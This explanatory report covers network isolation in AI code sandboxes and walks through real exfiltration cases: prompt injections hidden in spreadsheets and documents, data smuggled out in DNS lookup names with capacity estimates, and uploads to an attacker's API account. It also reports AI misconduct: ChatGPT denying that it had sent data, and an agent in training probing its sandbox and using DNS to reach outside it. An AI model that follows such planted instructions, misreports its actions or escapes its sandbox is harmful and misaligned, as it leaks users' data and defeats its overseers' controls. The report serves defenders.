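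Vercel blocks DNS lookups in its strictest mode. Cloudflare's sandboxes allow them even when a developer has turned off internet access, but only through Cloudflare's own name servers. Cloudflare argues that this prevents programs from sending data to name servers of their choice, and it does stop them from contacting an attacker's server directly. But a name server normally forwards lookups for names it doesn't know, so this restriction alone may not keep data from reaching that server.

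Domain name lookups don't seem to work in OpenAI's closed containers. The July 2026 complaint about ChatGPT's failed web requests included an error message showing that the sandbox couldn't find the address of Apple's website, and a second user reproduced the problem. *Responses API Outage* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a similar test that a developer ran on the API containers in April. Lookups failed there too when the network was disabled, but the developer was investigating a fault in OpenAI's network at the time, so this test is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

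E2B says that turning off network access has the same effect as a rule that blocks every address. DNS lookups should therefore fail too, because the rule would also block the addresses of name servers.

When an E2B customer blocks everything except a few named sites, E2B also permits traffic to 8.8.8.8, a public name server run by Google, so that programs can find those sites. This exception covers all traffic to that server, and adding the server to the list of blocked addresses doesn't remove it. In June 2026, E2B described the exception without offering a way to turn it off. By late November it had added a setting that lets customers choose different name servers or allow none. A customer who wants no outside traffic at all is better off using the switch that turns off network access than a short list of permitted sites.

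Customers who want to check that the switch works can get a misleading result. E2B's firewall accepts a connection before deciding whether to allow it, so a program in a closed sandbox may report that it has connected to a website when nothing has reached the site. The way to tell is to look for an actual reply. (Someone who saw only the first message might conclude that the switch was broken.)

Developers can also restore a sandbox's internet access by accident. When they change the network settings of a running E2B sandbox, the new settings replace all the old ones, so a developer who wants to change one rule has to resend the others too. If the update leaves out the earlier restrictions, the sandbox would presumably have full internet access again, because E2B allows it by default.

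### Traffic coming in

Blocking a sandbox's outgoing traffic doesn't help much if outsiders can connect to the sandbox and collect the data. E2B gives its sandboxes web addresses so that people can use programs running inside them, such as a website an agent has just built. For a long time these addresses were public by default, so anyone who knew one could use it.

This was particularly risky for the code interpreter because one of the addresses leads to the server that receives and runs code. E2B warns that if the sandbox is public, anyone with that address can run code in it and read its files. An outsider could copy the payroll spreadsheet this way without needing a hidden instruction.

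Computer scientists would call such an address a capability, a reference that both identifies something and gives its holder the right to use it. Capabilities can control access well, but only if they stay with their intended holders. Web addresses often reach other people, because users paste them into messages and software records them in logs.

E2B projects created since 30 October 2026 are private by default. A visitor needs an access token as well as the address, but E2B's software sends the token automatically, so most developers shouldn't notice a difference. Older projects keep their previous default, which is public if the owner never saved a setting, so long-standing customers have to make the change themselves. Sandboxes that were already running also stay as they were, even if a customer pauses and resumes them.

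Older versions of E2B's Python library can override the new default. If a developer sets another network option without specifying public access, these versions request a public sandbox. A developer who adds a list of blocked destinations to make a sandbox safer could therefore make it publicly accessible. E2B recommends upgrading the library to version 2.60.0 or later, and developers can also explicitly set a sandbox to private.

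### Why the defaults differ

ChatGPT's code interpreter had no network access when OpenAI first tested it with users in 2023, as Willison noted in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*. E2B and Vercel, which sell to developers, leave the network on by default. These cases suggest that consumer chat tools started without network access, while services for developers started with it and let customers choose whether to keep it.

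That explanation has too many exceptions to be complete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell developers sandboxes that block network access by default. Microsoft's already did so in 2024, while still in preview, according to the company's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps (preview)*. Among consumer products, Claude's code tool has had limited internet access since its launch in September 2025. The code environment in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI sells to individual subscribers, appears to be open to the whole internet by default, according to Willison.

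The purpose of the sandbox seems to explain the defaults better than the type of customer does. A code interpreter mostly does calculations on files that the user supplies, so it loses little without network access. E2B and Vercel sell something closer to a general-purpose computer. Their customers want agents that can download a project, install what it needs and test it against live services. A new customer whose first program failed to connect might think the product was broken. ChatGPT Work also fits this explanation, since OpenAI presents it as a tool for completing whole tasks.

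The claude.ai defaults fit less well, because individual users and Enterprise customers use the same tool for the same purpose. Anthropic may have reasoned that a large organisation has someone who can decide which sites to permit, while an individual just wants the tool to work. But this gives the riskier setting to individuals, who have the least help in judging the risk. Anthropic advises cautious organisations to start with the network off and open it in stages.

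### Who bears the risk?

If a service blocks network access and the customer can't turn it on, the provider has taken responsibility for stopping the code from sending data out. ChatGPT Chat and the Claude API's code tool both work this way. If a program in either one sent a payroll office's salary data to a stranger, it would be hard to blame the office, because it had no control over network access.

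When a service blocks network access by default but lets customers turn it on, customers who do so take on the risk. OpenAI tells developers to permit only sites that they trust and "that attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data". It also suggests recording which sites each session contacts and reviewing those records regularly. Few customers can judge whether an attacker could use a large public website to receive data. Once data reaches another company, that company's storage rules apply instead of OpenAI's.

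Individual claude.ai users carry some of this risk by default because their network access is on from the start. The approved list covers GitHub, several public package collections and Anthropic's API, and in October 2025 Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated a leak through it. Anthropic has other defences, including a prompt injection detector that can stop the program. It also recommends that users watch Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly, but a payroll worker who asked for a chart probably won't read the code.

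With an open default, the customer bears the risk from the start, even if nobody there has read the documentation. E2B does prevent all sandboxes from sending traffic to the private address ranges that organisations use for their internal networks, and customers can't lift this block. It helps protect internal systems from code in the sandbox, but a program can still send a customer's files to a public website.

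Dreadnode runs AI agents in E2B's sandboxes for its own users, and its *Sandbox isolation and network access* sets out who is responsible for what. E2B keeps the sandboxes separate from one another and enforces the network rules that Dreadnode supplies. Dreadnode also controls who can use each sandbox. The user decides which data and passwords to put in and which sites the agent needs to reach. If the user doesn't name any sites, an ordinary sandbox can contact the whole public internet.

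Dreadnode has handled some of this well. For evaluations, in which an agent attempts a set task, it blocks all of the agent's outgoing traffic except to the services it needs. If a user permits a specific site for any sandbox, Dreadnode blocks the rest of the internet except its own services and the sources of software packages. If a user asks for restrictions that the underlying sandbox provider can't enforce, Dreadnode refuses to run the job, which is safer than running it unprotected with only a warning.

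But these restrictions are set for each task, and an organisation's administrator can't use them to limit everyone. Anyone who can write a task can widen its access again, up to whatever the whole installation permits. Dreadnode also doesn't keep a complete record of the connections and name lookups made from inside a sandbox, so after a suspected leak, a customer might not be able to find out whether any data had left.

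If the payroll office's chart tool came from a software company that used a service like this, the office would be relying on network settings that at least three other companies helped determine, two of which it might not know existed.

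## How did data leave through name lookups when other traffic was blocked?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out of the code sandboxes of ChatGPT, AWS and Claude even though all three blocked ordinary web requests. The sandboxes still let programs look up domain names, and the researchers put the data in the names.

### How a lookup reaches a stranger

Suppose the hidden instruction in the payroll spreadsheet leads the model to write a program that contacts maria-52000.example.com. Here, "maria-52000" is an employee's name and salary, and example.com stands for a domain the attacker owns. To find the numerical address, the program sends the full name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for the sandbox and usually belongs to the provider.

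The resolver reuses recent answers, but nobody has looked up this name before, so it has to ask other servers. The .com servers direct it to the name server for example.com, and the resolver sends that server the full name. The owner of a domain chooses its name server and can read that server's query logs, so the attacker can learn Maria's salary from the name.

The attacker already has the salary before the program tries to connect to anything. When the program does try, the firewall blocks the connection and the program reports an error.

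The sandbox contacts only the resolver, which passes the name on to the attacker's server. By Lampson's transitivity rule, the customer would have to trust the resolver or confine it as well. But even a resolver that works as intended can be unsafe to call, because it forwards names to servers run by unknown parties.

Like the bill in Lampson's paper, a name can carry hidden data, and it has room for a lot more.

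### How much a name can carry

The 1987 internet standard for domain names allows 255 bytes for a whole name and 63 for each part between the dots, according to *Detecting DNS Tunnels Using Character Frequency Analysis* (2010). Some of the 255 bytes are overhead, so a written name can have at most 253 characters. The permitted characters are letters, digits and hyphens, and case doesn't matter, which leaves 37 different symbols. A program that uses 32 of them can store 5 bits in each character, because 5 bits have 32 possible values.

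If 150 of the characters carry data and the rest hold the attacker's domain, the dots and numbering to keep the pieces in order, one lookup carries 150 × 5 = 750 bits, or about 94 bytes. A 100 KB file needs about 1,070 lookups, which take about 107 seconds at ten a second.

The rate of ten lookups a second is an assumption, and a resolver might slow the program down. At that rate, a program could send about 840 KB during the 15 minutes that AWS's code interpreter runs by default, and about 27 MB during the eight-hour maximum. This would be a poor way to steal a large database, but a salary list for 200 people, at 30 bytes each, would take 64 lookups and less than seven seconds. A 256-bit access key would fit in a single lookup.

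File size also matters less when a language model sends the data, because the attacker can have it pick out and send only the valuable part.

Answers to lookups can also carry data, because the attacker's server chooses the numerical address it sends back, and an address has room for a few characters. The attacker can use these answers to send short commands into the sandbox, piece by piece, and receive the output through further lookups. This lets the attacker control the code inside the sandbox while it runs. The code still gains no control over anything outside, so this is a leak, although some of the researchers called it an escape.

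Software for sending other traffic through name lookups has existed since at least 2000, according to *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017). The same paper explains why monitoring only partly solves the problem. An hour of traffic may be enough to reveal one of the fast tools, but a slow leak of short messages can go unnoticed for much longer. If someone is logging lookups, a thousand strange names in two minutes should stand out, but a single lookup containing a password probably won't. Even a prompt alarm may come after the data has left.

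### ChatGPT: a leak without an approval prompt

OpenAI described ChatGPT's code environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. A custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and tools, can legitimately send data to an outside service, but ChatGPT first shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how lookups got around both protections. Web requests from the sandbox failed, but the resolver still looked up outside domain names. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out a summary of each message the user wrote afterwards, without any approval request appearing.

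The user would have to paste in the malicious prompt. This is plausible because people regularly copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and some might copy one that claims to unlock paid features. A custom GPT makes the attack easier because its creator can put the malicious instructions in the GPT itself.

Check Point Research built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described some symptoms. ChatGPT gave a medical assessment, and the researchers' server received the assessment and the patient's name from the PDF. ChatGPT denied having sent the data anywhere. A name and a short assessment might take 300 bytes, or four lookups based on the figures above. The researchers also used lookups to run commands in the sandbox, and the results went to their server without appearing in the conversation.

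OpenAI replied that it had already found the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published the research on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. This is only partly reassuring, because the leak was designed so that users wouldn't notice it.

### AWS: a fix, a withdrawal and a change of wording

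AWS originally said that the Sandbox mode of its AgentCore code interpreter provided "complete isolation with no external access". Sonrai Security quoted almost identical wording in its own research on the service.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) reported to AWS on 1 September 2025 that name lookups were leaving the sandbox. Its researcher Kinnaird McQuade had run a program that tried to contact an outside server. The connection seemed to fail, but the lookup showed up on a server McQuade was watching. AWS reproduced the problem within three days and asked BeyondTrust for a demonstration of two-way communication, which the company supplied in October.

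That demonstration began much like the payroll example, with hidden instructions in a spreadsheet file. The agent read the file and wrote a program that received commands through lookups. The sandbox also held credentials for the customer's AWS account, so BeyondTrust could read invented customer records from S3 storage and send them out through lookups too.

AWS put a fix into production on 1 November. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported the same weakness to AWS that day.

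Unit 42 noticed that the sandbox's configuration data included an address for uploading logs to S3. This suggested that the sandbox could look up Amazon's domain names, so the researchers tried others, and Google's also worked. They then looked up a name containing a test secret, and the query reached their own name server from an Amazon IP address.

On 23 December AWS told BeyondTrust that it would not fix the problem and would change its description of Sandbox mode instead. In the new description, AWS promised only "limited external network access". According to Unit 42, AWS added that the code interpreter could perform DNS resolution. AWS scored the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. That score is hard to reconcile with AWS's public statement that its services were "operating as expected".

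BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April, seven and a half months after the first report. Publication may have prompted the fix, since AWS had decided against one in December. By May, AWS's documentation page *Resource management* mentioned S3 access in Sandbox mode and no longer mentioned name lookups.

### Did S3 require open lookups?

AWS said in its defence that it had left name lookups on deliberately so that S3 would work. This argument has some merit. Customers use S3 to move files too large to send with a request, and BeyondTrust accepts that S3 access was a key customer requirement. A program normally reaches S3 by name, so it needs some way to find the address.

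The sandbox doesn't need the address of Google or of a domain that a stranger registered last week, so AWS could have used a resolver that answered lookups for Amazon's names and refused all others. A program could still hide a salary in a name ending in Amazon's domain, but that lookup would go to Amazon's own name servers, where the attacker normally couldn't read it.

The April repair shows that a limited resolver would have served the purpose AWS gave for leaving lookups open. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested Sandbox mode on 26 April. Lookups of Google and GitHub failed, while those of four Amazon services succeeded, though the sandbox could connect only to S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* also found that Google's name no longer resolved, and its program could still read and write files in S3.

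The first fix may have caused trouble. AWS never explained the "other factors", and two small tests can't show that every customer's work continued undisturbed. Such trouble could justify a delay while AWS found a better fix, but it doesn't support the claim that S3 needed unrestricted lookups. AWS could also have warned customers in September instead of leaving the promise of complete isolation in place for months.

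The limited resolver still allows access to S3, which gives data another way out. Sonrai Security found that a program in Sandbox mode could read and write files in another organisation's storage. It could therefore send the payroll spreadsheet directly to an attacker's storage instead of splitting it into thousands of names. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS intended the sandbox to reach S3 and can't know which storage each customer needs. But customers with confidential files can't assume that the repair of April 2026 closed every way out of Sandbox mode.

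AWS recommends VPC mode, which uses the customer's own private network, to anyone who needs complete isolation, but VPC mode alone doesn't block outside name lookups. Gebala set up a private network with no internet connection and found that Google's name still resolved, because Amazon's standard resolver for private networks looks up any name. Outside lookups failed only after Gebala added a DNS firewall, an optional AWS service that checks names against the customer's list. Gebala didn't try to send data to an outside name server, but Unit 42's experiment had already shown that a resolver of this kind will deliver it.

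AWS mentioned control over lookups as a benefit of VPC mode and told Unit 42 about the firewall. But since April, a customer who moved to VPC mode and changed nothing else would have had less restricted lookups than one who stayed in Sandbox mode.

### Claude: the same opening twice

Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes a data leak under the default settings of Claude's chat product. Anthropic sends web traffic from the product's sandbox through a proxy that refuses unapproved sites. The proxy worked, but the sandbox looked up a site's name before the proxy checked whether the site was approved.

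The researcher put a document in Google Drive that looked like a company policy on using Claude and included instructions to carry out a mandatory test of whether the sandbox blocked outside contact. The user asked only for a summary, but Claude followed the instructions. It saved an earlier message from the conversation in the sandbox and tried to contact an outside address that contained the message. The proxy refused the request, which made the isolation appear to work, but the message had already reached the researcher's server.

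Zenity reported the problem to Anthropic on 28 November 2025. Anthropic confirmed it on 4 December and paid a reward on 8 December. The researcher tested the sandbox again on 12 December and found the channel closed.

Some months later, while writing up the work, the researcher repeated the test and it succeeded, because a newer deployment had reopened the channel. This time the researcher built a two-way version, which started when Claude opened an uploaded pickle file, a format that can run code when loaded. Zenity reported it on 29 May 2026. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate the same day because another researcher had already reported the reopened channel. Anthropic reasoned, correctly, that blocking the outgoing lookup would also stop any commands coming back. Zenity's timeline ends there and lists no second fix.

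Four days before that report, Anthropic had published an article on how it contains Claude. It describes controls on outgoing traffic and a goal of setting "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach". Willison (2026), who often complains that vendors document their sandboxes poorly, called the article fantastic on 30 May. The praise was fair, because the article is unusually open about Anthropic's failures. But readers couldn't have learned from even the best documentation that a recent deployment had undone one of the protections.

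In early June 2025, Anthropic had also fixed a similar leak in Claude Code. Hidden instructions could make Claude Code send access keys from a developer's computer through name lookups. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* rates the flaw as high in severity. This was a different product, running code on the developer's own machine, but the data left the same way.

### What the three cases have in common

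| | ChatGPT | AWS AgentCore, Sandbox mode | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor had said | The code environment can't make direct outbound requests | "Complete isolation with no external access" | A proxy allows only approved sites |
| Who reported it | Check Point Research | BeyondTrust; Unit 42 | Zenity Labs |
| When | Not published | 1 September 2025; 17 November 2025 | 28 November 2025; again on 29 May 2026 |
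| What they sent out | Patient's name and medical assessment | Files from S3 storage; a test secret | An earlier message from the conversation |
| Vendor's reply | Had already found the problem | Fixed it, withdrew the fix, then called the behaviour intended | Accepted the report and paid a reward; closed the second as a duplicate |
| Channel closed | 20 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | By 12 December 2025, but open again by 29 May 2026 |

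All three vendors had blocked web traffic but left name lookups working as part of the infrastructure around the sandbox. Commercial sandboxes for analysing malicious software also often block web traffic but typically allow lookups, according to *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026). The study relied on lookups to get its own measurements out.

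Cloudflare restricts lookups to its own name servers, but this probably doesn't prevent this kind of leak, since the AWS lookups reached Unit 42 through Amazon's own resolver. E2B's exception for Google's name server presumably allows the same kind of leak unless the customer removes the exception.

Data can leave this way without an attacker. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which an agent in training probed the limits of its sandbox and found that the resolver could still reach outside it. The agent then used a public service to consult another company's chatbot through name lookups. Nobody had told it to do anything malicious. OpenAI paused tool-use training, evaluation and inference for its most capable models until it had dealt with the problem.

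Haryati and Zychlinski, who work for the security company JFrog, also trained a small open model to send out a secret through name lookups whenever it had access to a command line. It succeeded from a container whose firewall dropped all other traffic. A resolver that answered only for approved names stopped the leak, and any provider could install one. Each refused lookup also served as a warning, which is easier to detect than a suspicious-looking name. Given these results, Haryati and Zychlinski seem to go too far when they argue that a sandbox without name lookups "barely functions" and that no vendor can patch a danger that is carried in the model itself.

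Some sandboxes can work without a resolver. In April 2026, Pluto Security (2026) examined Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for developers. Programs in that sandbox can visit approved websites through a proxy but can't look up names themselves. When the researchers removed the proxy settings, lookups failed and a firewall blocked direct connections. This design is safe as long as the proxy checks each name before looking it up. At about the same time, a new deployment of another Anthropic product allowed direct lookups again.

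### What a regression test would have caught

Developers repeat a regression test after every change to make sure an old fault hasn't come back. In the test for this fault, a program in the sandbox looks up a name that nobody has used before, under a domain the testers own. The testers then check whether the query reaches the domain's name server, which would mean that data can leave the sandbox through name lookups.

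Testers have to check at the receiving end, because what they see from inside the sandbox can mislead them. On 26 January 2026, Willison (2026) reported that web requests from code were "entirely blocked" in his experiments with ChatGPT's sandbox. That was accurate, but OpenAI didn't finish fixing the name lookup problem until almost four weeks later. BeyondTrust's first attempt on AWS also looked like a failure from inside.

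A failed lookup doesn't prove that no data left the sandbox. A name server can record the query and reply that the name doesn't exist, so the program reports an error even though the data has already left. The failed lookups that a user posted in July in *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests* are a good sign that OpenAI's fix has lasted, but records from a name server would be better evidence.

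Such a test would have been most useful to Anthropic, which knew about the fault, had fixed it and had seen an outside researcher confirm the fix. Running the same check on each new deployment before customers used it should have revealed that the channel was open again. The test would have to run on the live service as well as on the developers' machines, because the network around a sandbox can change even when the sandbox's software hasn't.

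OpenAI would have needed the test earlier, when it first promised that the sandbox was offline. It may have had such a test, since it found the problem without Check Point's help, but it hasn't said how, or how long the channel had been open.

A test for leaks alone would have changed little for AWS, because it had confirmed the fault by 4 September and knew in November that withdrawing the fix would bring it back. AWS would have needed to check both that lookups of outside names fail and that S3 still works, so that fixing one didn't break the other. Gebala's experiment checked both, along with the other two network modes, in about six hours and for eight cents in AWS charges.

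## Is a short list of approved addresses safe?

Some jobs can't run in a completely closed sandbox because they need a little outside contact, perhaps with one database or one AI provider. Services that offer a partial connection usually use an allowlist, which names the only addresses the sandbox may contact. If the payroll office approved only its accounting service, a program that tried to send the salaries to an attacker's website would get an error. But the program could still send them to the attacker if the attacker had an account with the same accounting service.

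### How a filter checks a destination

Connections from the sandbox pass through a filter, usually a proxy or a firewall. The filter identifies the site the program is trying to reach and allows the connection only if that site is on the list.

Programs encrypt most web traffic but normally leave the name of the site readable. One computer may host hundreds of sites, so a program has to send the site's name before encryption starts. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a filter that reads this name and, for an ordinary approved site, forwards the connection without decrypting anything. The firewall runs outside the microVM, as Tuttle explained in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026), written for Vercel. It also applies the list to name lookups, so a program normally can't look up an attacker's domain. But if a customer approves only ranges of numerical addresses,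 programs can look up any name, and Vercel warns that code can send data out through these lookups.

This kind of filter doesn't detect which page a program asks for, whose account it uses or what it sends. If a program downloads a public price list from a site and then uploads every salary in the office to the same site, the two connections look alike apart from their size.

A program may be able to reach an unapproved site even when the firewall checks the site's name. A web request repeats the name inside its encrypted part, where a program can write a different one. If the same company hosts both sites, its servers may use the inner name and deliver the request to the unapproved site. Engineers call this domain fronting. Many hosting companies reject requests whose names don't match, but Vercel's firewall doesn't check for a mismatch by default. Vercel advises customers to approve specific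 addresses whose servers host nothing else. Customers can also have the firewall decrypt requests to a site and overwrite the inner name with the approved one.

E2B gives a similar warning about file storage services and content delivery networks, where approving one address can give access to others on the same servers. Its filter also recognises names only in ordinary web traffic on the two standard ports, and not in QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use. Since E2B makes customers block everything else before they approve a name, traffic the filter can't recognise should fail. The risk is that a developer gets an error, say from a database on an unusual port, and fixes it by approving a wide range of numerical addresses. The sandbox can then reach every server in that range.

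Developers also need to know whether the approved or the blocked list takes precedence when both cover the same address. E2B allows the address, while Vercel blocks it. A developer who copied both lists from Vercel to E2B could therefore open addresses that used to be blocked.

E2B makes an exception for Google's public name server, and switching to another public server leaves the same gap. E2B says a server that the customer runs is safer. Customers who allow no name server can still use approved sites, because E2B's filter connects to them by name, but the developer has to enter each approved name in a file inside the sandbox.

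### A stranger's account at an approved address

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, examined the short list of sites that Claude's chat sandbox could contact by default. Anthropic called the setting "Package managers only", but the first entry was Anthropic's own API, which developers use to access Claude and where an attacker can also have an account.

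Developers can upload files through the API, and each file goes to the account whose access key came with the request. Rehberger wrote a document containing hidden instructions and the key to an account that Rehberger controlled. When a test user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. The API accepted up to 30 MB per upload, and an attacker could send several files.

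After the attack first succeeded, Claude refused for some time, apparently because the document contained an access key. Rehberger eventually found instructions that Claude followed reliably.

Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the leak a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network settings were a security vulnerability. On 30 October Anthropic reversed its position, saying that such leaks were in scope and that its process had gone wrong. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the reversal came only after Rehberger had published the finding.

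Rehberger had the better argument, because although a more cautious model would have refused more often, only the sandbox can stop the upload once a model is fooled. Users who read the setting's name, "Package managers only", also had no reason to expect that the sandbox could upload files to a stranger's Anthropic account. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

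Anthropic hadn't made that change when it launched Claude Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the same leak in Cowork. In the test, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file that looked like a guide to analysing them but also contained instructions hidden from the user. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate containing parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval.

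PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists hidden instructions better, uploaded customer records by the same route. On 14 January, Willison (2026) called the attack a "creative workaround" in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic had known about it since October.

Anthropic had told Cowork's users to avoid giving it sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program. To spot the leak in PromptArmor's test, a user would have had to open the details of a command and notice that its access key belonged to someone else. Checking the logs afterwards might not help much, because Anthropic says such a leak appears there as a successful, authorised request.

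After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic said it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine, including how it interacts with the API, according to Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The finished fix, which Anthropic described in May, resembles Rehberger's suggestion. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the API, checks for the token that Anthropic issued to that machine for that session, and refuses requests that carry any other key. It also blocks request headers that would make a server fetch something on the program's behalf, since data could also leave that way.

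Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other developers' requests, so Anthropic put the check in a proxy inside the virtual machine instead of on the servers. That doesn't explain why the check isn't on the user's computer outside the virtual machine, where code that had taken over the virtual machine couldn't tamper with it. Vercel's firewall inspects requests outside the virtual machine in this way. Anthropic described the fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the chat sandbox that Rehberger tested was fixed too.

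The proxy wouldn't restrict tools that run outside the sandbox. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork security risks to watch*, Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the network controls entirely, which is "documented but easy to miss".

### Reaching a place and doing one thing there

Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely contact. After the Cowork leak, it suggested thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address lets code in the sandbox use every function available there.

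Suppose a shop owner sends an assistant to deposit the day's takings and tells the assistant to go only to the bank. The assistant could follow this rule and still pay the money into a friend's account. The owner meant to allow a deposit into the shop's account, but the rule restricts only where the assistant goes.

Cowork's allowlist had the same fault. It let a program reach the API, where the program's access depended on its key, and the sandbox let it use anyone's key. The session token limits that access to one user's session, as Anthropic presumably intended. Computer scientists call this kind of token a capability. A hidden instruction may still make Claude upload a file, but the file should go to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. Anthropic can also revoke the token without affecting the user's own access.

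AWS's Sandbox mode has a similar fault, because it approves S3 as a whole and not just the customer's own storage.

An allowlist's safety depends less on its length than on whether a stranger could receive data at any of its addresses. Ten internal servers that only the customer can read may be safer than one popular website where anyone can open a free account. The same question applies to servers that supply software packages, which are common entries on these lists.

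Vercel and E2B let customers set up a check like Anthropic's for other services. The customer gives the provider an access key, and the provider's firewall adds it to requests after they leave the sandbox, so the code inside never holds the key. Vercel's firewall also overwrites any key the program put in the same place, so a request that left the sandbox with an attacker's key would arrive with the customer's. Customers can restrict access further. In Tuttle's example, a program may submit results to one part of a service but can't read anything else there.

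To do this, the firewall must decrypt the request. It answers in place of the website, using a certificate that the provider has configured the sandbox to trust, and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates and reject the provider's. E2B warns that this can happen with Node.js and with Requests, a popular Python library, until the developer changes the settings for those tools. A developer in a hurry might remove the firewall rule instead of changing those settings.

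A Vercel customer can also easily leave a gap. If a rule covers only some requests to a site, the firewall adds the key to those and sends the others on unchanged. A program with an attacker's key could make a request that the rule doesn't cover and reach the attacker's account, much as in the Cowork leak. To prevent this, the customer has to add a final rule that refuses every request the earlier rules didn't match. Vercel explains this clearly in its documentation, but refusing such requests by default would have been safer.

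Customers who need finer control can have Vercel send requests through their own proxy. The payroll office's proxy, for example, could remove names from a table before it is sent, or block all uploads. But someone would have to write and maintain this new software, and Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggests that mistakes in it are likely.

Docker made a mistake of this kind in Docker Sandboxes, its product for isolating coding agents. Developers can extend an agent with kits, including kits written by other people. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which sites it could use but didn't check them again on later runs. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that whoever controlled the kit could publish an update naming a new destination, and Docker would send the developer's real access key there without asking. The developer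 only had to have approved the kit once, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Docker's security logs didn't show that it had added a key to the request. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026. SC Media advises developers to review their existing approvals and replace their keys if they find anything suspicious. Keeping a key out of the sandbox is still a good idea, but the software that holds the key has to check where it is sending it every time.

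### When the filter gets it wrong

An allowlist can also fail because the filter doesn't apply it correctly. Claude Code's network sandbox, which runs on developers' computers, had two such faults. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025. It sends all outgoing traffic through a local proxy, which is supposed to block any site the developer hasn't approved.

The first fault was that the software enforced network restrictions only if developers had approved at least one site, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. Developers who left the list empty to block everything therefore got no protection. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November. Vercel's firewall handles this case more sensibly by blocking everything when the list is empty.

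The second fault was that the proxy and the operating system could interpret the same specially written address differently. The proxy treated the address as part of an approved domain and let it through, and the operating system then connected to a different site. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the fault to Anthropic, said it had been there since the sandbox became generally available, which means it lasted more than five months.

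Anthropic marked Guan's report as a duplicate. It told SecurityWeek that its security team had already found the flaw and that it had shipped the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before the report. Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version, released in April.

Guan's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't told its users. Anthropic left the second fault out of its release notes and didn't give it an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The first fault had an entry, but under the name of a software library that few Claude Code users would recognise. In its reply, Anthropic addressed who found the second fault first, which is a separate matter. A developer whose filter had been failing for months would want to know, if only to replace any access keys that might have leaked.

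In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a leak from Vercel Sandbox that may be harder to fix. Computers use digital certificates to prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection, and checking a certificate can involve contacting another server. AIR designed a certificate that a program in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The approved server then contacted a server controlled by the attacker and passed on the stolen information. The sandbox had contacted only a site on its list, so "from the sandbox perspective, everything looked fine", according to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman.

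Only data gets out, although Hoffman called this an escape. The leak works only if an approved server responds to the certificate in the right way, so some allowlists are probably more exposed than others.

Hoffman said Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately answer a request for comment for *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Hoffman said the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

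Two months earlier, Tuttle had written for Vercel that a sandbox must account for every path by which untrusted code can communicate. An allowlist may never fully meet that standard, because some of those paths run through other companies' servers. Vercel's customers should be able to avoid this particular leak by blocking all traffic, because the program then has no approved server to use.

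## What happens when the sandbox may install packages?

Blocking all traffic also stops a program from downloading packages, the bundles of ready-made code that many programs rely on. Developers usually get packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). If the payroll office's salary file came from an old accounting system, for example, the model might need a package that reads that system's format. Without the package, the model would have to write the code itself or give up.

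### Four ways to supply a package

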